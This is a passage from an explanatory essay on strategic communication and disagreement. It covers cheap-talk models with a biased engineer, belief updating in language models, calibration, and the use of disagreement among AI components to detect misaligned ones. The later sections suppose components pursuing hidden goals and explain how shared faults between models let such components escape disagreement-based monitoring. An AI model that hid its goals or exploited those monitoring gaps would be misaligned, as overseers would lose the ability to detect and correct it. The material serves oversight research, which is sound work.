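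Suppose the manager believed whatever Clara reported. If the wear were 0.35, she would say 0.45 and get exactly the budget she wants. If he learned to subtract 0.1, she would have a reason to add 0.2, so he can't rely on exact reports. In a 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model, the lecturer remarks that an adviser who likes military intervention hides this from the president and says instead that the conflict is really serious.

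Clara can still be believable if she is vague. Suppose she says only whether the wear is "low" or "high", with the split at some value *s*. If the manager hears "low", he sets the budget at the middle of the lower range, *s*/2. If he hears "high", he sets it at the middle of the upper range, (1 + *s*)/2. Clara will report truthfully on both sides of the split only if she doesn't care which word she uses when the wear is exactly *s*. The budget she wants at that point, *s* + 0.1, must therefore be halfway between the two budgets on offer:

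*s* + 0.1 = ½ × [*s*/2 + (1 + *s*)/2] = *s*/2 + 1/4.

This gives *s* = 0.3, with budgets of 0.15 and 0.65. If the wear is 0.25, Clara wants a budget of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15, so she truthfully says "low". If the wear is 0.35, she wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so she truthfully says "high".

She can't credibly be more precise. A rule in Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024) implies that each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 here. With three ranges, the second would have to be longer than 0.4 and the third longer than 0.8, so they would not fit on the scale. At a bias of 0.25, the second range would have to be a full unit longer than the first, so not even two would fit. The table applies the rule to several biases. The typical error is the square root of the manager's average squared error.

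| Clara's bias | Most ranges she can distinguish | Where the splits are | Manager's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.29 |

The last row is what he would get by ignoring her. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in Sobel and Crawford's proof that such ranges exist, but confirmed the theorem and repaired the proof.

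A bias of 0.1 therefore hurts the manager more than an error of 0.1. He would do better to let Clara set the budget, since it would then never be off by more than 0.1. According to Wolitzky, his best rule would be to let her choose any budget up to 0.9. The distrust hurts Clara too. Her average loss is about 0.041, but it would be 0.01 if she could commit to exact, honest reports.

The limit of 0.25 applies to a single message, and longer conversations help somewhat. In *Straight Talk*, Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) describe conversations with several rounds, in which chance decides after each round whether the two keep talking. Such conversations can convey some information up to a bias of 1/√8, or about 0.35. In an example of Wolitzky's with a bias of 0.1, the speaker first says whether the state is above 0.2. If it is, she has a 5/9 chance of being allowed to say whether it is also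 above 0.4. Clara would admit to very low wear, because if she denied it, the conversation might end there and leave her with a budget too high even for her. But the manager's average squared error falls only from 0.0308 to 0.0300. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) get the same small improvement from a channel that replaces one message in 126 with a random one.

### Why the agreement theorem does not cover such reports

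Suppose the wear is 0.35 and Clara has said "high". Clara knows the wear isn't above 0.5, so she gives that a probability of 0. The manager considers everything from 0.3 to 1 equally likely, so he gives it a probability of 0.5/0.7, or 71%. They started with the same prior, both updated correctly, and Clara's statement was true. But "high" doesn't reveal her posterior, so her posterior never becomes common knowledge and the theorem doesn't apply. She can't fix this by adding that the wear is below 0.5, because the manager can't trust such a precise claim.

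The model determines how much Clara's messages reveal, but not which words she uses. She might say "0.75" whenever the wear is above 0.3. A manager who knows she does this would not be fooled and would set the budget at 0.65. An outsider reading the record would see her name a higher figure than the manager every time and might conclude that one of them was being stubborn.

All this assumes that the manager knows about Clara's bias. If he thinks she has no stake in the budget, he will believe her when she says 0.45, and she will get exactly what she wants. She therefore has good reason to hide her conflict of interest, which makes her less useful to him when he knows about it.

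### Changing the stakes

An observer who suspects a hidden goal can check whether the speaker's errors favour it. Suppose Clara's estimates of wear are too high for nine out of ten machines. If she were equally likely to err in either direction, she would overestimate the wear on nine or more only about 1% of the time. But a pessimistic prior about machines or a habit of misreading a gauge would also make her estimates too high.

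These explanations can lead to different reports when Clara's interest changes but the evidence doesn't. In the model, if the wear is 0.2, Clara says "low" when her bias is 0.1 and "high" when her bias is 0.2, because the split between "low" and "high" falls from 0.3 to 0.1. A gloomy inspector with no stake in the outcome would give the same report in both cases.

The observer could toss a coin for each machine to decide whether Clara's team or an outside contractor will maintain it, and tell Clara the result before she inspects it. If she overestimates the wear by 0.1 on both groups of machines, her team's work probably isn't the reason. If she does so only on the machines her team will maintain, it probably is. The choice should be random because a manager might choose the contractor for reasons connected with the wear. The observer should also ask Clara for a number rather than a verdict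 such as "unsafe", because an honest engineer may call a part unsafe at a lower probability of failure when a failure would be worse.

A positive result doesn't prove that Clara is lying, since motivated reasoning also depends on the stakes, as it did in the lawsuit experiments. Timing can help separate lying from motivated reasoning. Participants who learned their role late showed less bias, which suggests that people don't easily change a belief they have already formed to suit their interests. So if Clara has finished her inspection, hears that a contractor will do the work, and immediately lowers her estimate, she was probably not reporting what she believed. If she doesn't lower it, she may be sincere, or she may just want to look consistent with her first number.

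The test can also miss a goal if the observer changes the wrong stake. Clara may want to protect the supplier's reputation and not care about her team's workload. One reader of Davis's follow-up essay described a harder case. Alice's wish to protect her belief in God influences her view of the Cold War, which affects her opinion about export controls on computer chips. She has no stake in the export controls, so changing what she stands to gain from them would not reveal the cause.

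### Why agreement clears nobody

A speaker with a hidden goal may avoid disagreeing because disagreement would attract attention. In a model by Thordal-Le Quement, a decision maker pays to consult experts one at a time. Some are unbiased and others want his action to be as high as possible, but he can't tell which. The biased experts imitate the unbiased ones, partly to discourage him from consulting anyone else. As a result, he can end up worse off when there are more experts, more of them are unbiased, or advice gets cheaper.

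Punishing disagreement isn't a reliable solution either. Wolitzky describes a decision maker who asks two advisers the same question and threatens to do something they would both hate if their answers differ. Neither then gains by lying if the other tells the truth. But honest advisers sometimes make mistakes, and that possibility can make the scheme fail. The threat would also give advisers who share a goal a reason to agree on a story beforehand.

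It is often better to ask a question whose answer doesn't affect the speaker's interests. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and wants to sell one of them, no matter which. Nobody should believe her if she says that both are excellent, but she has no reason to lie about which is better. Her answer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer benefits too. Similarly, Clara's claim that a machine needs a lot of work may be worth little, but the manager can trust her more about whether the motor or the bearings need it more. This stops working if she secretly prefers one kind of work to the other.

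### Offering a bet

A bet makes it costly to misstate a belief. Suppose Clara says that a part has a 60% chance of failing and Dan says 20%. They could agree that Dan pays her $60 if it fails and she pays him $40 if it doesn't. Clara expects to gain 0.6 × $60 − 0.4 × $40 = $20, and Dan, by his own estimate, also expects to gain $20. But if Clara secretly agrees with Dan, she expects to lose $20. If she refused the bet, it would look like an admission that she doesn't believe what she says.

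She may have several innocent reasons to refuse, however. She may dislike risk. If losing a dollar bothers her two and a half times as much as winning one pleases her, the bet is worth $36 − $40 = −$4 to her, and she will turn it down even though she is sincere. She may also suspect that Dan knows more than she does. If he has just come back from the laboratory, his offer is evidence that the part is sound. And if the two have a common prior, it can't be common knowledge that both expect to gain, so reluctance to bet may only mean that each is learning from the other's offer. If both are still eager to bet after hearing each other out, they are probably sincere, but at least one is relying on something other than shared assumptions and evidence.

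Accepting the bet isn't always a sign of sincerity either. If Clara will earn $10,000 when the manager replaces the part, she can afford an expected loss of $20 to look convincing. She might also accept the bet as insurance against losing a bonus if the part fails. And if she maintains the part, the bet gives her a reason to let it fail.

Lowering the stakes of a bet reduces the problem of risk but worsens the problem of side interests. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studied a speaker who can use both cheap talk and a second kind of message that carries a penalty for misreporting. As that penalty becomes small, the results approach those of pure cheap talk. The model isn't about betting, but it suggests that a small bet won't keep a speaker honest if they have a lot to gain from misreporting.

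The manager could instead charge Clara for inaccuracy, so that she doesn't have to bet against someone who may know more. Suppose he fines her *K* dollars times the squared difference between her stated probability and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and no failure as 0. If she believes *p* but says *r*, her average fine is *K*(*r* − *p*)² higher than if she had said *p*. If each percentage point she adds to her estimate is worth $10 to her, or $1,000 for the whole scale, she does best to exaggerate by 1,000/(2*K*). She adds 10 percentage points when *K* is $5,000 and one when *K* is $50,000, so a larger fine reduces the exaggeration but never removes it.

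Bets and fines, like payments for correct survey answers, can test only whether people believe what they say. Someone who has deceived herself will willingly bet on her opinion. A bet is fairly good evidence of sincerity only if it is large compared with what the speaker could gain by misleading people, and a refusal to bet is weak evidence of insincerity.

### When both sides give way

People with hidden goals can also end a dispute by trading concessions. In Davis's example, Jade and Ruby both think of themselves as truth-seekers. Jade mistakes things that aren't green for green 20% of the time, and Ruby mistakes things that aren't red for red 20% of the time. They quarrel about the colours of a series of grey objects.

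| | Judged green | Judged red |
|---|---|---|
| Jade, before | 20% | 0% |
| Ruby, before | 0% | 20% |
| Both, after giving way to each other | 20% | 20% |
| The truth | 0% | 0% |

A well-meaning friend urges them to trust each other more. Jade only minds when Ruby denies that something is green, and Ruby only minds when Jade denies that something is red. So each gives way on the colour the other cares about, and they agree that 20% of the objects are green and 20% are red. They are happier, but both are now wrong about both colours, when each had been right about one.

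Davis thinks Jade should have stood her ground about red and suggested comparing the objects with colour swatches. Ruby needs to hear Jade's disagreement, even if it may seem stubborn, and Jade needs Ruby to do the same for her about green.

Something similar could happen if Clara wants to keep a supplier and Dan wants to avoid redesigning a part. After a long meeting, they might report that the supplier is reliable and the design is sound. They may have persuaded each other, or each may have conceded the other's point in return for their own. An honest compromise about what to do, such as splitting a budget, can look much the same, but whether a design is sound doesn't depend on what anyone concedes. An observer can ask Clara what changed her mind about the design, and ask Dan the same about the supplier. If neither can name a test result or an argument, the observer should have someone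 with no stake in either question examine the supplier's record and the design separately.

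## How much disagreement to expect between AI models that are not at fault

Developers increasingly give one task to several AI models, which divide the work or check each other's results. If two of the models keep disagreeing about a fact, an observer may suspect one of them of having a hidden goal, just as she might suspect Clara or Dan. To judge whether the disagreement supports that suspicion, she needs to know how much models disagree when nothing is wrong with their goals.

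Most such models are language models, which write text by repeatedly picking a word or part of a word at random, with probabilities that depend on the text so far. At first sight, they meet the agreement theorem's conditions better than people do. Two copies of one model have had the same training, so they are about as close to having a common prior as possible, and each can read everything the other writes.

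### Whether models have beliefs to disagree about

Konigsberg argues in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?* that the theorem still doesn't apply to language models, because they have no beliefs. A model may write that there is a 70% chance of rain because those words are a likely continuation of the text, without having assigned any probability to rain. If it changes its answer after reading another model's reply, then in Konigsberg's view it has only produced a new output for a new input, without revising a belief.

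Konigsberg uses the term *pseudo-disagreement* for different outputs that don't come from different evidence about the world. When two people with a common prior disagree, each can infer that the other has seen something they haven't. But two copies of a model given the same prompt have the same evidence, and their answers differ only because of the random choice of words. Konigsberg extends this to models from different companies. Different training changes how a model turns inputs into outputs, but in Konigsberg's view it doesn't give the model private information about the question, so disagreement between models would be evidence about the models and not about the world.

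Two copies of a model given the same prompt may disagree often, even if neither is at fault. If the model answers "yes" to a question in 70% of its runs, two runs will give different answers 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. But two different models can disagree just as often. If one answers "yes" in 90% of its runs and the other in 60%, their answers will also differ 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42% of the time. An observer therefore learns little from a single disagreement. She can learn more by running each model many times and comparing how often each answers "yes". Fifty runs of each would usually be enough to tell these two cases apart.

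Konigsberg's argument is weaker when the agents have read different things. Two coding agents may each have read a different half of the files in a program that is too large for either to read in full. If one has found a serious error in its half, it has private information in Aumann's sense, and the other agent's optimism is a sign that it hasn't seen the error. Different training can have the same effect. If only one model's training data included a report on a drug's side effects, that model has private information about the drug. Konigsberg's argument does hold for differences that carry no information about the world, such as the random numbers used to start training.

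A model's outputs can also be evidence even if the model has no beliefs. Konigsberg remarks that a thermometer tracks temperature without believing that it is cold. But people are right to rely on thermometers, and if two side by side show different temperatures, at least one is wrong. A thermometer's reading is evidence about the weather because it would have been different on a warmer day. An observer can check whether a model's forecasts are evidence too by collecting a thousand of them and seeing whether the claims it gave a 70% probability came true 70% of the time. If they did, its next 70% forecast is worth taking seriously, whether or not the model believes it.

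Konigsberg does accept that widely varying answers can be a useful sign that a question is difficult or badly posed. This is a weaker version of the same point, since an observer should be less sure of any single answer to a difficult question.

### How a model's estimates change

The theorem assumes that a model's numbers not only behave like beliefs but also change according to Bayes' rule. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tests this on small models by comparing the change that Bayes' rule requires with the change that occurred. In one example, a speaker says he prefers reading social observers, and the researchers measured how this changed the probabilities a model gave to Shakespeare and Jane Austen as his favourite author. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two authors should change by a factor that depends on how likely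 the model thinks an admirer of each would be to say this.

Across 6,460 comparisons of this kind, larger models followed Bayes' rule more closely. The correlation between required and actual changes was 0.66 for a Llama model with 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 0.74 for one with 8 billion. But all the models reacted too weakly. Evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 4, like one cracked sample in Clara and Dan's stress tests, would typically have multiplied them by 1.5 to 2. Imran and colleagues suspect that this is related to how improbable the wording of their evidence was. They tested only models with up to 14 billion parameters and no training beyond learning to predict text, so the result is weak evidence about the much larger models in use today.

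He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used a test that doesn't require knowing how strong the evidence is. By the martingale property, nobody should be able to predict from a Bayesian's present belief which way it will change. He and colleagues therefore took a model's belief on many questions before and after it reasoned about them, and fitted a straight line:

change in belief = *M* × starting belief + constant + error.

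The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. If *b*ᵢ is the starting belief on question *i* and Δ*b*ᵢ is the change, the usual formula for a fitted slope gives

*M* = Σ(Δ*b*ᵢ − average Δ*b*)(*b*ᵢ − average *b*) / Σ(*b*ᵢ − average *b*)².

Suppose a model starts at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on four questions and ends at 17%, 39%, 61% and 83%. The formula gives *M* = 0.1. The model has become more confident in the answers it already favored, which He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*. A Bayesian's score should be close to zero over many questions. A negative score means that high estimates tend to fall and low ones tend to rise.

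They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question. Some were forecasting questions from the websites Metaculus and Polymarket. Others were from r/ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. For the rest, the models were given a scientific paper's abstract and reviews and had to judge whether a conference had accepted it. When models reasoned step by step on their own, 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and type of question had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions.

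These scores are for a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up. Suppose two copies of a model happen to start at 40% and 60% on the same question, and each reasons alone. If a score of 0.1 applies to them, the gap between them grows by a tenth at every step and reaches 32 percentage points after five. So random variation and mild entrenchment could produce a sizeable disagreement between identical models.

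Telling the models to think critically made little difference. Their average score was 0.072 with this instruction and 0.075 with no instruction. When two copies of a model debated, 12 of the 18 scores on forecasts were negative and none was clearly different from zero, but all 18 scores on papers were positive.

Greater entrenchment was associated with worse forecasts. He and colleagues measured accuracy by the average squared error, which is 0.25 for a forecaster who always says 50%. On forecasting questions where models reasoned alone, an entrenchment score of zero corresponded to an error slightly below 0.25, and a score of 0.04 to an error above it. They did not establish the same link for papers, perhaps because conferences' decisions are erratic.

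The score can miss predictable changes. If a model raises every estimate by 10 points, the direction of its next change is predictable, but the slope is zero. The score can also flag harmless changes. A model that starts with a cautious statement and gives its considered view later will seem to entrench itself, even if that view is well founded.

### When new evidence arrives

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measure to five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found the opposite of entrenchment. Each model searched for the best of many possible combinations, such as the ingredients and temperature for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, it proposed a few experiments and then received the results from an existing table of data.

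The scores were negative throughout. A model might become far too confident in an ingredient after one good result and then have to lower its estimate. This happened whether the prompt gave the ingredients' real names, replaced them with generic labels, or disguised the task as a choice among things like cars, animals and trees. The models' estimates moved about three times as far after the first results as in later rounds.

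The two findings are compatible, because He and colleagues studied models that were mostly reasoning about information they already had, while Akke and colleagues kept giving them new data. A model could become more entrenched in its view while it reasons alone and then overreact to the next result. An observer therefore shouldn't treat every predictable change in a model's estimates as a sign of a hidden goal. She should first measure how the estimates usually drift on similar questions that have no bearing on such a goal, and then check whether they drift differently on the question she cares about.

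Akke and colleagues also found a mismatch between what models said and what they did that could easily look like insincerity. The models' reasoning mentioned exploring new possibilities 92% of the time, but they mostly chose combinations close to ones already listed in the prompt. For models without a statistical tool, the strength of their stated intention to explore was unrelated to how unusual their choices were. When the researchers gave models such a tool and removed the list of earlier results, the models' choices matched their stated intentions much better. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models meant to explore but were bad at it.

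### Reading a model's beliefs through another model

Both teams had another model read the reasoning and judge how confident that reasoning was. He et al. used GPT-4o, because models' reports of their own confidence are often unreliable. GPT-4o's judgements correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people who each read about 20 problems, and at about 0.75 to 0.78 with those of other models. He et al. conclude that a biased judge is very unlikely to explain their results.

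Agreement of this kind still leaves room for random mistakes, and Akke and colleagues show that these distort the score. If the judge happens to read a starting belief as too high, it makes the starting point look higher and the change that follows look lower. Random misreadings therefore make even a perfect reasoner seem to overreact. If *V* is the variance of the true beliefs and σ² is the variance of the judge's errors, a Bayesian's expected score is

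−σ² / (*V* + σ²)

instead of zero. Suppose true beliefs typically vary by 20 percentage points and the judge's errors by 5. The score is then −25/(400 + 25), or about −0.06, which is larger than the average effect that He and colleagues found for forecasts.

Akke and colleagues corrected for this by replacing the starting belief with the judge's reading from one step earlier. The judge may have misread that one too, but that mistake doesn't affect the change they were trying to predict. In a test on a simulated perfect reasoner with noisy readings, the correction moved the score from −0.035 to 0.002. The language models' scores stayed negative after the correction. Beliefs inferred from the experiments the models chose also broadly matched the judge's readings, with a correlation of 0.76.

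Random errors push the score down, so they can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, and they may have hidden some of the entrenchment. A systematic error could explain the positive scores. If a judge mistakes a longer argument for a more confident one, beliefs will seem to move away from 50% as the text gets longer. An observer can test for this by showing the judge passages of different lengths whose writers stated the same confidence.

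### Agreement without a common prior

Two models from different companies don't share a prior, and neither reasons perfectly. But Collina and colleagues showed, with their example of a doctor and a predictive model, that calibration in response to each other's numbers can replace a shared prior and perfect reasoning as conditions for agreement.

Developers can make a model meet this standard. Collina and colleagues describe a procedure that takes any predictive model and uses past outcomes to adjust its later answers, so that it stays approximately calibrated whoever it talks to. In a larger group, one member can serve as a hub, which must be calibrated towards every other member, while the others need to be calibrated only towards the hub. The number of times each member must speak doesn't grow with the size of the group.

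As with the doctor and the model, frequent disagreement over hundreds of similar questions with known answers suggests poor calibration, which is a fault in a model's forecasts but not a sign of a hidden goal.

Calibrated models can also get stuck at 50%, as Ann and Bob did with their two coins. For example, a program might crash whenever a setting in one file differs from a setting in another. If each setting is equally likely to be on or off, and each model has read only one of the files, both models would stay at 50% on whether the program will crash.

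*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition that rules this out. Whenever a rule using both files would predict better than a constant guess, some rule using only one file must also do so, at least slightly. The two settings fail this condition because neither helps without the other. The condition would hold if the program's running time were the sum of the time each file takes, since a slow file makes a slow program more likely whatever is in the other file.

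Each agent must also make good use of its own file. In the cases where it gave a particular reply to a particular number from the other agent, no simple rule based on its own file should have predicted better. If both agents meet this standard, enough rounds of exchange will make their predictions about as accurate as the best simple rule that uses both files, although neither agent has seen the other's. Perfect Bayesians with a common prior meet the standard automatically, so when they agree, they are at least as accurate as the best weighted sum of their combined evidence.

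### Why exchanging recommendations can stall

These results require agents to exchange probabilities, but AI agents may simply tell each other what they would do. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, give an example where this loses essential information. Agents A and B must choose between "yes" and "no". The answer depends on three bits, *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. A knows *b*₁ and *b*₃, and B knows *b*₂. The probability that "yes" is right is

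0.5 + 0.20*b*₁ + 0.15*b*₁*b*₂ + 0.10*b*₁*b*₂*b*₃.

Suppose the bits are +1, −1 and +1. "Yes" then has a probability of 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 45%, so "no" is the better choice. A starts without *b*₂, so the last two terms average to zero and its estimate is 70%.

| Turn | Agent | Message if they exchange probabilities | Message if they exchange recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 70% | Yes |
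| 2 | B | 55% | Yes |
| 3 | A | 45%, so "no" | Yes |

B can work out from A's first message, whether it is a number or a recommendation, that *b*₁ is +1. B then arrives at 55%, but would have arrived at 85% if *b*₂ had been +1. If B sends the number, A can infer *b*₂ and calculate the right answer. If B sends only a recommendation, it is "yes" in both cases, so A learns nothing from it and they both recommend "yes" forever. They settle on the worse option whenever *b*₂ is −1 and *b*₃ is +1, which is a quarter of the time. The loss is small in this example because the worse option is still right 45% of the time.

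An observer would see the two agents agree completely from the start. If she then asked for their probabilities, A would give 70% and B 55%. After talking at length, they would still be 15 percentage points apart, with neither at fault.

Shi and colleagues then tested the idea on six-by-six mazes. Each agent had a map with half the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents exchanged messages about the next move over four rounds. Small neural networks trained for the task solved more mazes when they exchanged probabilities than when they exchanged moves.

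The advantage depended on sound probabilities. Performance collapsed when the researchers distorted the messages by altering their confidence and pulling them towards the previous speaker's message. The three-bit example shows why. Suppose B understates its opinion and leans towards A's, sending 72% instead of 55%, and 96% instead of 85%. A expects either 55% or 85%. If it receives 72%, which is closer to 85%, A wrongly concludes that *b*₂ is +1 and becomes 95% sure of "yes", when the right figure is 45%.

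B's message still contains the information that A needs. For example, a record of past conversations might show that "yes" was right 55% of the time when A had sent 70% and B had replied with 72%. Someone with that record could replace the 72% with 55% before passing it on. Shi and colleagues trained a small network to make corrections like this from the current and previous messages. These corrections recovered nearly all the performance that the networks had lost.

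They then gave the mazes to four language models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5 and two small versions of GPT-5.4. Having the models write down probabilities helped GPT-4.1-mini slightly, but the other three did no better than when they exchanged moves, and sometimes did worse. Correcting the probabilities at least doubled the average success rate of all four after four rounds.

Part of that gain had little to do with communication. The correct move in these mazes was down or right 97% of the time, so the correction could learn to make up and left less likely. For the smallest GPT-5.4 model, a crude rule that replaced every preference for up or left with an even split between down and right worked about as well as the full correction. For GPT-5, the full correction did slightly better than the crude rule after several rounds. The experiment is good evidence that the models' own probabilities were unreliable,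 but weaker evidence that large models can use subtle differences between corrected probabilities.

The researchers also ran a model ten times and passed on how often it chose each move. This helped GPT-4.1-mini about as much as the correction did, but worked no better than written probabilities for the smallest GPT-5.4 model. When these two models passed on their full answers, including their reasoning, their success rates fell close to zero. The GPT-5.4 model could understand the mazes, since it solved more than 85% of them when it saw the whole map. Agents that exchange more text don't necessarily share more useful information.

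### More agents and more objectives

A large group may need a great deal of communication even if its members reason perfectly. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers *N* agents, human or AI, who start with different priors and must come to agree on *M* objectives, such as helpfulness and privacy. For each objective, their estimates of how well it is met must come within ε of each other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nayebi proves that in the worst case they need at least on the order of

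*M N*² log(1/ε)

bits of communication, however much computing power they have. Twice as many agents need four times as many bits. For ten agents with ten objectives, the bound is 250 times as large as for two agents with one. Precision is cheaper, since aiming for one percentage point instead of ten only doubles it.

This bound does little to excuse two models that still disagree after exchanging several pages about one question, because for one question the bound is very few bits. For some methods of reaching agreement, however, Nayebi proves a higher bound that includes the term *M N*²*D*ν, where *D* is the number of possible states of the world and ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are. Thirty yes-or-no facts are enough to make *D* more than a billion. With a common prior, ν is zero and this term disappears, which fits Aaronson's result that agreement needn't take longer when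 two people know more.

Nayebi's bounds are for the most difficult objectives and priors, so ordinary questions may take much less communication. Nayebi concludes that developers should have agents agree on a short list of objectives instead of trying to cover everything people value. An observer has a related reason to start with pairs of models and single questions. A hundred agents may fail to agree on a hundred objectives simply because they have not communicated enough.

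### Innocent causes to rule out

A model's answer may also depend on how the question is worded. Konigsberg points out that a model may contradict itself when asked whether a claim is true and then whether its opposite is false, but offers no measurements. Akke and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 chose a certain group of amino acids too often when the prompt named the protein TrpB, although those amino acids gave worse results on average. Two copies of the model could therefore disagree because only one was given the name.

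Such habits can be very consistent. In another of the chemical tasks, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 kept avoiding the best available ingredient, with or without step-by-step reasoning and statistical tools. Nothing in the task gave either model a reason to want that ingredient to fail, though a person who repeatedly avoided it might have one. An observer should check for the following causes before considering a hidden goal.

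| Innocent cause | How it can produce disagreement | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | The random choice of words leads to different answers from the same prompt | Run each model many times and compare how often it gives each answer |
| Wording | A name or turn of phrase changes the answer | Give both models the same question in several wordings, including its opposite |
| Context | The models have read different material, or cling to whatever is in the prompt | Give both the same material, then remove parts of it |
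| Poor calibration | One model's 90% means no more than another's 70% | Compare past probabilities with outcomes, and correct them before comparing the models |
| Deference to the previous speaker | An estimate depends on who spoke last, and the next agent misreads it | Collect separate estimates before any discussion, then change the order of speaking |
| Too little exchange | Recommendations leave out the evidence behind them | Ask for probabilities and specific findings, and allow more rounds |

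## Using disagreement among AI components to detect misalignment

Once an observer has ruled out innocent causes of disagreement between AI models, they can treat any remaining disagreement as a warning. Suppose a company builds a system out of several AI models or agents, called *components*. A component is *misaligned* if it pursues goals other than those its designers or users intended. If such a goal affects its answers, it should disagree with aligned components more often than they disagree with each other.

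Disagreement would then work like a blood test for a rare disease. How strongly it indicates misalignment would depend on how common misalignment is, how often misaligned components disagree with others, and how often sound ones do.

### What an alarm is worth

Nobody knows these rates for real systems, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose 1% of components are misaligned. The observer compares each component with a second one on a question where a hidden goal might matter, and counts an alarm if the two still disagree after exchanging their probabilities and findings. This happens with 60% of misaligned components and 10% of sound ones. If she tests 10,000 components, she should expect these results:

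| | Misaligned | Sound | Share misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 60 | 990 | 5.7% |
| No alarm | 40 | 8,910 | 0.4% |
| All components | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |

An alarm therefore raises the probability of misalignment from 1% to about 6%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.4%. Most alarms are false because sound components are much more common than misaligned ones. An alarm justifies examining a component more closely, but it isn't enough to conclude that the component has a hidden goal.

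Repeating the test helps. Each alarm multiplies the odds of misalignment by 60/10, or 6, so three alarms on independent questions would raise the probability to 69%. But if one innocent habit, such as overreacting to a certain word, causes all three, the second and third alarms add almost no evidence.

The test gets much worse if the second component has the same fault as the one under test. Suppose this happens in four cases out of five, and a shared fault causes no extra disagreement. Of the 100 misaligned components, 80 then set off the alarm at the same 10% rate as sound ones, giving 8 alarms. The other 20 still set it off 60% of the time, giving 12. The detection rate falls from 60% to 20%, and a component that sets off the alarm has only a 2% chance of being misaligned.

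However many questions pass without an alarm, the probability of misalignment never falls below about 0.8%, because components with shared faults look exactly like sound ones.

### Evidence that models share faults

Nobody has measured how often two models share a hidden goal, but several teams have measured how often they share mistakes. Counting agreements isn't enough, because accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. If two models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, a standard measure of shared error gives them a score of 0.5.

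Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to use the models' probabilities and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain the trend.

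*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with a simpler measure. It counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

| Set of questions | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if they chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

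Models from the same company were more alike, but accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

These are mistakes on multiple-choice questions, and two models could learn the same misconception from the same web pages without having the same goals. But similar training could also give models similar goals, and because their mistakes are similar, an observer can't assume their other faults are independent. The models in both studies are much weaker than the best ones now. If the trend has continued, today's models share more of their mistakes.

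An observer who uses disagreement between models as an alarm should worry most about cases where two models agree on something false. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this *false agreement*. They had 15 open models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, judge whether claims from five datasets were true, which gave 498 combinations of model pair and dataset. On average, both models in a pair accepted 30.2% of the false claims, partly because the models tended to say yes. Correcting for this tendency reduced the figure to 13.3%.

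Gorbett and colleagues split false agreement into two parts. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

The first part is what independent errors would produce by coincidence, and the second comes from correlation. Of the 13.3%, 9.3 percentage points came from coincidence and 4.0 from correlation. So making the models more accurate can help more than making them more different. Suppose each model accepts 30% of false claims and ρ is 0.25. Both models then accept 14.3% of false claims. Halving the correlation reduces this to 11.6%, but reducing each model's error rate to 20% reduces it to 8%.

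This may be why pairing models from different families helped so little. Gorbett and colleagues tested such pairs using *probes*, simple classifiers that label a claim true or false based on a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, choosing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

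They also describe a way to catch some false agreements without knowing the truth. The observer asks both models separately about two claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted a false one. On three of the datasets, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false agreements in the models' answers after the correction for saying yes. In the rest, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so its answers were consistent and the check could not distinguish them from correct answers.

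### How many independent judges a panel contains

The observer could add more components and treat a lone dissenter as the suspect. How much this helps depends again on correlation. If the errors of *n* judges all have the same variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n*.

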